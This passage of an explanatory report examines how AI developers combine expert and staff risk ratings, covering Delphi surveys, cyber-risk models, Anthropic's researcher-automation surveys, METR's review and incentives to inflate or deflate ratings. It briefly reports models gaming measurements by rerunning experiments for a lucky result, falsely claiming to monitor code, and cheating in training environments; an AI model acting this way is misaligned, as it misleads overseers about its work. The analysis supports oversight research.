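| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

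This format lets a rater express uncertainty that a single score would hide. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" and one who splits them evenly between "negligible" and "catastrophic" both give an average severity of 3. But the first expects a limited accident, and the second thinks there is an even chance of a catastrophe.

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the experts' distributions. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

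| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. If eighteen independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated.

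The averages also leave open how far the experts agreed. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone said about 21.5%. It could also come from one in which 80% of the experts said 5% and the rest said 87.5%, and then the median would be only 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did diverge sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes. They set a formal test of consensus for the study's other ratings, of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not for severity. (Their methods section requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median rating exactly, while a supplement says more than 50%.)

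For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for a bias that such experts share, and there are reasons to suspect one. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. The respondents also rated the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that concern them most. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

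Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because they set a higher bar for a catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, though that is the difference between 21.5% and about 2%.

The experts may also have had different events in mind. A loss of $100 billion and the death of more than a million people both count as catastrophic on this scale, so one expert might have been thinking of expensive cybercrime and another of a pandemic. Experts also had to imagine their own policies from a brief description of pragmatic mitigations, so the drop from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

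The repeated rounds could correct some misunderstandings, but they also exposed the experts to the same information. In the third round, they could read an AI-written summary of each other's comments on severity, and any distortion in it could have influenced many of them at once. The survey also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so someone who left a rating unchanged may have reconsidered and kept it, or may just have clicked through.

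The study is therefore better evidence of what these specialists worry about than of how likely a catastrophe is. The order of the risks may be more trustworthy than the percentages, since a general tendency to worry would raise all the percentages. But the top five average severities differ by only 0.05 points.

### Estimating each step of an attack

The experts in the Delphi study had to judge a whole category of risk at once. SaferAI instead asks experts about one step at a time and calculates the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

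Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The team first estimated these values assuming attackers get no real help from AI. Experts then estimated how the values would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task.

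The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The model has ten factors, and the experts estimated each one at five levels of AI ability, so each person gave up to 50 estimates. Each estimate included the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert was that the truth lay between the two extremes. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed the results in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then gave final estimates alone. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, so the experts didn't have to agree.

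The team turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and combined them by simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, with equal probability, then draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times.

Using one expert's estimates at a time preserves the relationship between them, which can change the result. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 10 attacks with a 1% success rate. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives 10 and 0.1 successful attacks, for an average of 5.05. If the company averaged the experts' estimates before multiplying, it would get 55 attacks with a 5.5% success rate, or about 3 successful attacks.

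Because every expert has equal weight, the average of the simulated results behaves like the mean in the five-rater case. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found that the average damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. A few very large values pulled the average up. A company that reported the median instead would have stated a lower risk from the same answers.

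The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should arguably give wider ranges, since many colleagues disagree with them. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. If all experts are weighted equally, that estimate counts as much as any other.

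The nine models require thousands of estimates, too many for nine experts to provide, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

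The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model with different instructions. One human expert checked all these estimates for implausible values, which should catch large mistakes but not a consistent tendency to guess low.

### Whether to use numbers at all

SaferAI's main argument for numerical estimates is that people already make them without saying so. Its undated post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical argument about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. One person says a disaster is quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, says 5% is acceptable. Until someone gives a number, neither can tell whether they disagree about how large the risk is or how much risk is tolerable.

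Errors are also easier to notice when predictions are numerical. If risk modelers predict that AI will increase the damage from an attack tenfold and the damage stays flat, they have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any result. Testing numerical predictions is still hard in practice, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge in describing the method, because AI abilities and criminal activity are changing at the same time.

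The SaferAI post also points to nuclear power, where engineers' early estimates of accident risk were poor. But producing them forced experts to publish their methods and let outsiders criticise them, and both the estimates and the reactors improved. AI developers could do the same, although reactor designs changed far more slowly than AI models do.

A combined figure such as 4.4% looks like a precise measurement even when the individual estimates range from 0.1% to 20%. SaferAI's method can also miss the worst outcomes, because experts estimate their uncertainty about an average, not how widely individual attacks vary. The method treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that works. The team behind the nine cyber models advises against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers for now.

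Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, an Oxford memo based on a meeting of experts, propose a compromise. Developers would use numerical estimates where they can model a risk reasonably well. Where the margin of error is unacceptably large, they would describe a series of increasingly serious scenarios and sort systems by those. Cybersecurity suits numbers because companies and governments already record many attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. Loss of control is much harder, since the possible outcomes vary so widely. (Campos and two other authors of the memo also worked on SaferAI's method, so this is not an independent endorsement of it.)

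The compromise seems right for deciding whether a model passes a limit. But raters could still write down numbers for the harder risks, with ranges and reasons, because this takes little effort and shows where they disagree. It would be a mistake to keep only the average of these estimates and treat it as a fact about the model.

### What developers disclose about their rules

No developer appears to have published a formula or voting rule for combining its own raters' estimates. The frameworks mostly specify who decides; at OpenAI, for example, it is the chief executive. NVIDIA's rule of taking the highest level applies to the features of a product, not to the opinions of several raters.

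OpenAI hasn't said how many people contribute to its estimates of probability and severity, or what it does when they disagree. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about one capability, which gave it individual answers to count.

When an executive makes the final decision after hearing everyone else, the executive's judgment has all the weight. This can work better than a formula if the executive recognises a good argument from a lone dissenter, but it works badly if the executive wants to release the model and looks for a reason to do so. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the company keeps the individual ratings.

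A company that does use a formula should choose it before seeing the ratings. Otherwise, someone who wanted a particular answer in the cyberattack case could pick anything from 0.76% to 20% and truthfully say it came from the same five raters.

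## A staff survey used as a rating: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". That ability defined the AI R&D-4 capability threshold in its policy at the time.

Anthropic had built tests to rule this ability out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. On a set of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.612. Anthropic would have ruled the threshold out if the score had been below 0.6. The model failed some tests, such as the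 harder part of one on writing a compiler, but Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence.

Passing the tests did not show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, because the tests consist of short, well-defined tasks and the job includes vague projects that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore asked its own staff whether the model could do the job.

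### Sixteen people and one question

The survey went to sixteen members of the technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but for this one the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't know it well.

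The main question was whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability above 50%. These were the first answers:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many high answers would count against the model. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many" high answers, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of sixteen could arguably count as either many or few.

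Anthropic then contacted all five people who had given a high answer. It says several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic writes that in the follow-ups, each of the five either turned out to have been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

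The system card gives both the first answers and the final count, so readers could see that they differed. In the card, Anthropic also admitted that its case for ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and that the model was in a "gray zone".

A different survey result would have changed little about the release. AI R&D-4 required security that Anthropic already had in place and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, and the company had already promised to write such a report. The survey mattered more in the February Risk Report, where Anthropic used it as the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and therefore that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

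### Rechecking only the high answers

Anthropic had a good reason to ask about contradictory answers. But it followed up only with people who had given high answers, and low answers can also be mistakes.

Suppose that four of the sixteen really believe the model will probably meet the threshold, and that each person has a one in five chance of ticking the wrong answer. On average, the survey would then produce these answers:

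| | High answers | Low answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 people who hold the higher view | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 12 people who don't | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Total | 5.6 | 10.4 |

If the company perfectly rechecks only the high answers, it removes the 2.4 mistaken ones and is left with 3.2. It misses the 0.8 people who hold the higher view but ticked the lower answer. Rechecking everyone would give the correct count of four.

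In this example, rechecking only the high answers still gets closer to the true count than not rechecking, because 3.2 is nearer to four than 5.6 is. But it does more harm as more people hold the higher view. If eight of the sixteen held it, mistakes in the two directions would cancel out and the first count would average the correct eight. Rechecking only the high answers would lower that average to 6.4. The method is therefore least reliable when staff are evenly split, which is when the company most needs an accurate count.

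This bias alone probably doesn't explain how five high answers became none. If four people had really held the higher view, a perfect recheck would have found none of them only if all four had ticked the wrong answer at first, a 1 in 625 chance. So either hardly anyone held that view, or some people changed their answers during the follow-ups.

The first explanation is plausible, because with the same error rate, sixteen people who all thought the threshold unlikely would still produce five or more high answers about one time in five. But Anthropic's description also includes people who became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. They may have thought harder about the question or sensed which answer their employer preferred. Some of the other eleven might have changed their minds in the opposite direction if anyone had asked them to reflect.

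METR considered this a minor issue in its review of the Risk Report. Its reviewers thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but had no reason to think the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone. The reviewers had seen only summaries of those conversations.

The reviewers found that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a low one, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

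### What the survey could not show

Even sixteen clear answers of "unlikely" would not have supported a rating of "very low", because the lowest option covered every probability from 0 to 50%. If all sixteen respondents had put the probability at 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety level at stake, and began by telling staff that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell people the survey's purpose, but warned that this heading could anchor them to a low estimate.

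METR also doubted that staff could answer such a question accurately. Its controlled trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's judgments about its effect on their own work. It especially doubted that staff could estimate what a model they had hardly used could do with better tools.

The sample was also small. If sixteen randomly chosen employees all give a low answer, up to about 17% of the staff could still give a higher one (at 95% confidence). Asking more people would narrow that range, but it would not remove errors that colleagues share.

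Even a perfect survey would not have been enough to support the risk rating. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's entire job. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously before a model could do that, for instance if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

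### Agreement on other evidence

METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (8 May 2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But its reviewers write that they would probably have disagreed if they had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

The reviewers relied on METR's tests of the model and on its record in public use. After months of deployment, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating much of any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used it, which helped, but the reviewers still needed the tests and the public record.

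The public record didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so Anthropic couldn't have used it. The later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't make the survey a good way to assess the next model.

The review includes several recommendations for future surveys:

- Offer a much lower option, such as "very unlikely" (under 1%), or let people write in any percentage.
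- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording.
- Track other signs of faster progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

The first change would cost almost nothing and would probably help most.

METR published two versions of the review. In the original, it assesses the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and specifying that the question concerned "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, so it leaves out those two criticisms. METR recommends that people read the original.

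Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and it could also veto publication. It did neither, and METR was free to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. Anthropic received a list of METR's criticisms in March and a draft of the review in April. METR describes the process as a pilot and wants to limit the company to redactions in future.

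METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although Anthropic and other companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. The published review is critical enough that Anthropic doesn't seem to have softened it much. However, a veto matters most for reviews that are never published, and outsiders can't count those.

### The survey for Claude Mythos Preview

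Anthropic repeated the survey with eighteen people for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Five high answers out of eighteen is similar to the initial count for Opus 4.6, which was five out of sixteen.

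Nobody followed up with the respondents this time. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before. It was right to publish the unadjusted answers, but it used the earlier follow-ups as a reason to discount answers about a stronger model without checking whether anyone had misunderstood the question again.

Anthropic considered the results consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos* that this was the wrong question. As one commenter read his argument (the post seems to contain a stray "not"), Anthropic should have asked whether the answers were inconsistent with the model being able to replace one, and they weren't. This is a fair criticism of a test meant to rule out a danger. Five high answers from eighteen people could come from a company whose model is well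 short of the threshold, or one whose model has just reached it in a few kinds of work.

The survey also mattered less by then because the threshold had changed. To cross it under the revised policy, a model has to be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would not necessarily meet either condition.

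Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The company called this an informed decision but conceded that its basis was hard to make clear to outsiders. A survey of sixteen people at least produces answers that a reviewer can recount, as METR did, which isn't possible with one executive's impressions.

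To illustrate the judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of the same code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic found these examples by searching its internal reports for failures, so they don't show how often the model did good work.

### Fourfold productivity

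Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. For Opus 4.6, the sixteen people had estimated productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was dissatisfied with the new figure because Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it asked the question. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much the figure's meaning depends on the definition of "four times as productive". The phrase could mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

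On the stronger reading, the post estimates that overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic. It calculates that a fourfold gain in labour would make research only about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55), because experiments also need computing power. It then attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which lowers the overall gain further.

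The post describes the exponent of 0.55 as uncertain and values of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Those values would put progress at about 1.3 and 2.1 times its normal speed, so the same survey answer could imply progress well below Anthropic's threshold or just above it.

The post's best guess is that the real effect was equivalent to Anthropic's staff working about 1.55 times as fast. It also disputes Anthropic's interpretation of its own number. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under the post's assumptions, a little over fivefold would be enough.

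Redwood Research suggests that outsiders should run these surveys, preferably in the same way at every company. METR wants a larger sample, whereas Redwood is most interested in employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought about forecasting. The larger sample would better show what the staff believe, but the informed group may be closer to the truth about the model. A company could survey both groups and publish the results separately.

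### Ratings without a new survey

Anthropic did not survey its staff about Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. It applied its conclusions about Mythos Preview to the new model instead. It also replaced the automated research tests in its reporting with examples of failures flagged in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions. In one session, Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring a set of code changes when nothing was running. Anthropic acknowledged that such examples are relevant to whether the model could replace its researchers, but do not settle whether it is already speeding up their work dramatically.

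That second question had become more pressing by August, when the next Risk Report came out. Axios writes that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research on their own. The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but according to ai.rud.is it did so with less confidence, because its best tests of individual tasks could no longer show whether a model was below the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the new report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that it had not.

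## Competition for limited mitigation resources

A rater can also get a rating wrong on purpose. If a high rating brings a team more engineers, the team has a reason to rate its risk higher than it believes it is (*inflation*). If a high rating would leave the team worse off, the team has a reason to rate its risk lower than it believes it is (*deflation*).

Nobody has publicly documented a case of raters at an AI company inflating their ratings to win resources. The reason to expect it is an argument with five premises:

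1. Companies use risk ratings to decide which risks get engineers, computing power and managers' attention.
2. There isn't enough of these for every risk.
3. Some raters, or their teams, gain when the risk they rate gets more.
4. The rating scale leaves room for judgment.
5. Colleagues rarely find out that a rating was wrong.

If all five are true, some raters will probably inflate their ratings. The evidence is strongest for scarcity, which two companies described in some detail in August 2026.

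### Scarcity in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, many workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that people couldn't proceed with their workloads during the upgrades.

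Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored models use to produce their answers and actions (inference compute). On a full cluster, engineers would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to make room. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to everything OpenAI runs, and the overhead varies a lot between workloads. A spokesperson said the overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

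Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic was short of people, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

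Reviewers also fell behind. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that automated checks flagged. Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways for models to cheat.

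Safeguards clearly compete with other work for people and machines, but it is much less clear that teams use their risk ratings to compete with each other for these resources.

### Objections to the other premises

A company can allocate staff by a central plan, so that teams gain nothing directly from their ratings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, many of the company's safety goals need large efforts by people across different departments. The April reassignment fits this description, since the security team directed it for the whole company. If leaders set budgets once or twice a year, one inflated rating may change nothing. But leaders still have to learn which risks need more staff, and the people who know a risk best are usually the ones working on it. Teams may therefore just compete during budget planning instead.

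Professional norms are a good reason to doubt that raters would inflate a risk rating to get a bigger team. Most people who choose safety work presumably want fewer disasters, and an inflated rating could take engineers away from a worse risk. Norms offer less protection against high ratings that raters sincerely believe. A biologist who has spent ten years worrying about pandemics may sincerely rate an outbreak higher than anyone else would, and that rating would redirect engineers just as an inflated one would. A biologist who thinks managers underestimate pandemics might also exaggerate without feeling dishonest.

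Test results limit how far a rater can exaggerate. A team can't easily claim that a model solved a task when the logs show that it failed. Economists who study communication distinguish between people who can withhold facts but can't lie about them and people who can say anything without direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum. A team that reports test scores is near the first end, although it can still choose which tests to show. A team that reports whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has much more freedom. Such judgments can differ widely even when nobody is trying to mislead, as with the two engineers who scored the same chatbot 8 and 48.

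Reputation should also restrain raters, because colleagues work together for years and will stop believing someone who keeps raising false alarms. This works well for frequent problems such as server failures, but badly for catastrophes. If one rater puts the yearly chance of an outbreak at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, a year without an outbreak is at least 99.9% likely under either estimate, so the company learns almost nothing from such a year about who was right. And if the extra engineers fix the problem, nobody learns how bad it would have been.

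A general reputation for inflating ratings can disadvantage even honest raters. A manager who suspects that everyone adds two points may subtract two from every rating. A rater who believes a risk is 6 then has to report 8 for the manager to treat it as a 6.

The premises about allocation and personal gain are the least certain, because outsiders don't know how AI companies divide staff between mitigation teams, or whether managers get larger teams when the risks they handle are rated high.

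### Dividing nine engineers

Suppose a company has nine engineers to divide between a biology team and a cybersecurity team. Each team rates the risk in its own area from 1 to 10, and the company splits the engineers in proportion to the ratings. (This treats a 6 as twice a 3, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify, but managers may well do it anyway.) The honest ratings are 6 for biology and 3 for cybersecurity.

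| Biology rating | Cybersecurity rating | Biology engineers | Cybersecurity engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A team that reports *r* while the other reports *s* gets 9*r*/(*r* + *s*) engineers. This number rises with *r* whatever the other team reports, so a team that wants as many engineers as possible should always report 10. If the biology team reported its risk accurately while the other team reported 10, it would drop to 3.4 engineers, so it has to exaggerate too, even though its risk is larger.

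Once both teams report 10, their ratings carry no information, because the company would see the same two numbers if the honest ratings were 9 and 1. It gives each team 4.5 engineers, which is 1.5 fewer than the biology team would get if both teams rated honestly.

Teams may inflate their requests even if they want only as many engineers as they need. Suppose two teams need six engineers each, and nine are shared in proportion to what each team requests. If both ask for six, each gets 4.5. If one asks for ten while the other still asks for six, the first gets about 5.6, closer to the six it needs. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* models a similar problem, in which a supplier can't fill every shop's order. In the model, shops order more than they need under a broad class of allocation rules, and no rule that makes them order honestly also maximises their total profits.

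### What an interested rater can communicate

In the nine-engineer model, both teams want more staff regardless of the facts. Real raters are more likely to agree with their managers about most things and want somewhat more done about the risk they rate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice of this kind. In its model, an informed person sends a message to someone who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it and the decision-maker can't check it.

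They showed that the adviser ends up reporting only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the advice is more useful to the decision-maker when the two people's preferences are more similar.

In a common version of the cheap-talk model, which appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the manager wants the response to match the true risk, and the rater wants it to be higher by a fixed amount. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the rater wants a response one point above it. If the manager believed exact ratings, the rater would add a point to every one. The manager would learn to subtract it, the rater would add more, and exact ratings would become useless.

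A rater can still report honestly if there are only two broad categories. Suppose the rater says "low" for risks from 0 to 3 and "high" for risks from 3 to 10, and the manager responds with the middle of the reported range, 1.5 or 6.5. A rater who sees a risk of exactly 3 wants a response of 4, which is equally far from both. For any smaller risk the rater prefers the response to "low", and for any larger one the response to "high", so the rater has no reason to lie.

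If the rater wants only half a point more mitigation than the manager does, the ratings can distinguish three categories of risk: 0 to 1.3, 1.3 to 4.7, and 4.7 to 10. If the rater wants at least 2.5 points more, the ratings can't distinguish any categories, and the manager should ignore them. The top category is always the widest, so a rater who wants more done can describe small risks more precisely than large ones, which is a problem for a company that most needs to tell its large risks apart.

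A scale with a few levels may therefore lose less information than it seems to, since a rater with a stake in the result couldn't have communicated finer ratings credibly. But defining the levels doesn't determine where raters draw the boundary between them. If the company defined "high" as anything above 5, a rater who wants one extra point would still rate a risk of 4 as "high".

According to the lecture notes, an adviser whose wishes don't depend on the facts must, in equilibrium, be equally happy with the consequences of every message they ever send. A team that always wants more engineers is in this position. If one rating brought more engineers than another, the team would always choose it. So in equilibrium, the team's ratings can't affect how many engineers it gets.

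Raters usually attach evidence that colleagues can question, so the cheap-talk model is most relevant to the parts of a rating that nobody can check.

### When scarcity pushes ratings down

Now suppose the cybersecurity team has nine engineers of its own and must assign one to safeguards for each point in its rating. If it honestly reports a 6, it keeps three engineers for its planned work, but if it reports a 3, it keeps six. Engineers are just as scarce as before, but now the team gains by rating its risk too low.

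A high rating can also lead to a long wait for review. If colleagues flag twelve training environments a week and reviewers can check only ten, forty will be waiting after twenty weeks, and a newly flagged one will have to wait four weeks. A researcher who would have reported a doubtful environment when the wait was two days may then decide that it is probably fine.

Both situations resemble conditions at AI companies. Anthropic asked the people responsible for training environments to test and fix their own, and at the end of August some high-risk environments were still on hold awaiting manual review. At OpenAI, a researcher whose work counted as cyber-related had to meet the strictest security requirements before continuing, and so would have had a reason to argue that the work wasn't cyber-related. OpenAI's decision to move safety work first also gave people a reason to describe their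 projects as safety research, though nothing suggests that anyone did so misleadingly.

Anthropic has reported one pattern that looks like deflation. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't give a motive or say that the reviewers gained anything, and reviewers who were falling behind could have made these mistakes honestly.

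The same rating can give people in a company opposing incentives. After OpenAI's precautionary rating of Astra in August, a monitoring team could have asked for more staff and computing power, while researchers who wanted to run the model had to wait. Company-wide pressure to launch also weighs against such a rating. These pressures might partly cancel out, but the result would depend on who took part in the committee's decision.

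### Evidence from public grants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to list the sites that most needed protection. It wanted a national database to help it decide where to spend money. A state that expected more money for a longer list had a reason to pad it.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) describes the assets that states submitted. Over a year, the inspectors interviewed officials, visited nine states, read documents and examined the database twice. By January 2006, the database held 77,069 assets, including a petting zoo, a doughnut shop and the Mule Day Parade. Indiana had 8,591 assets, more than any other state and about 50% more than New York, while Vermont had 70. Of the 3,773 malls listed, only 399 met the department's size criterion of a million square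 feet.

Most of this apparent inflation came from how the department requested assets and how states counted them. The department's first request, in 2003, gave the states minimal guidance. In 2004 it sent more detailed criteria but kept them general to encourage states to submit anything they thought important, and it then included every asset they submitted. States also counted assets differently, with New York listing 739 subway stations and California listing the whole Bay Area rail system as one item. The inspectors concluded that the variation appeared to come more from differences in reporting standards than from differences in risk.

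Some of the evidence counts against a deliberate attempt to win money. State officials were repeatedly surprised to learn that the database included the lists from 2003, and one said the department should delete them. Officials also told the inspectors that they preferred short, accurate lists and worried that they had reported too little. Florida left out its schools, although they serve as shelters during disasters. The database marked 32,631 assets as not nationally significant, three times as many as it marked significant, and a state that wanted money would hardly volunteer that label. (The department filled in some of these labels itself, so they don't all show what the states thought.)

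However, the inspectors also found evidence that states and other bodies had submitted some assets "for reasons other than state or local criticality assessments". They don't specify the reasons, but the submitters may have wanted grants or may have wanted to be thorough.

The link between the database and grant decisions was also weak. In the 2005 budget year, grant managers made only limited use of the database because they didn't know it well enough or didn't trust it. For several programmes they relied on other sources, such as Coast Guard data for port security. They used the database more in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* also reports the department's defence that the database was an inventory rather than a list of critical assets, and that it supported grant decisions but didn't determine them.

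The case therefore shows large-scale inconsistency, while deliberate inflation remains possible but unproven. It also shows that honest confusion can do much of the same damage as deliberate inflation. Managers who distrusted the list went elsewhere for information, as they would if every team had given them a 10.

### Evidence from software bugs

People who report a software bug usually label its severity themselves, and a severe label can get the bug fixed sooner. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) checked these labels by comparing the ones that different people gave when they reported the same bug.

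Tian and colleagues used reports from three open-source projects. Developers had already marked which reports were duplicates, and each report had one of up to five labels from "trivial" to "blocker". They left out reports labeled "normal", because that is the default and some people leave it unchanged without thinking. This removed nearly four fifths of the duplicates.

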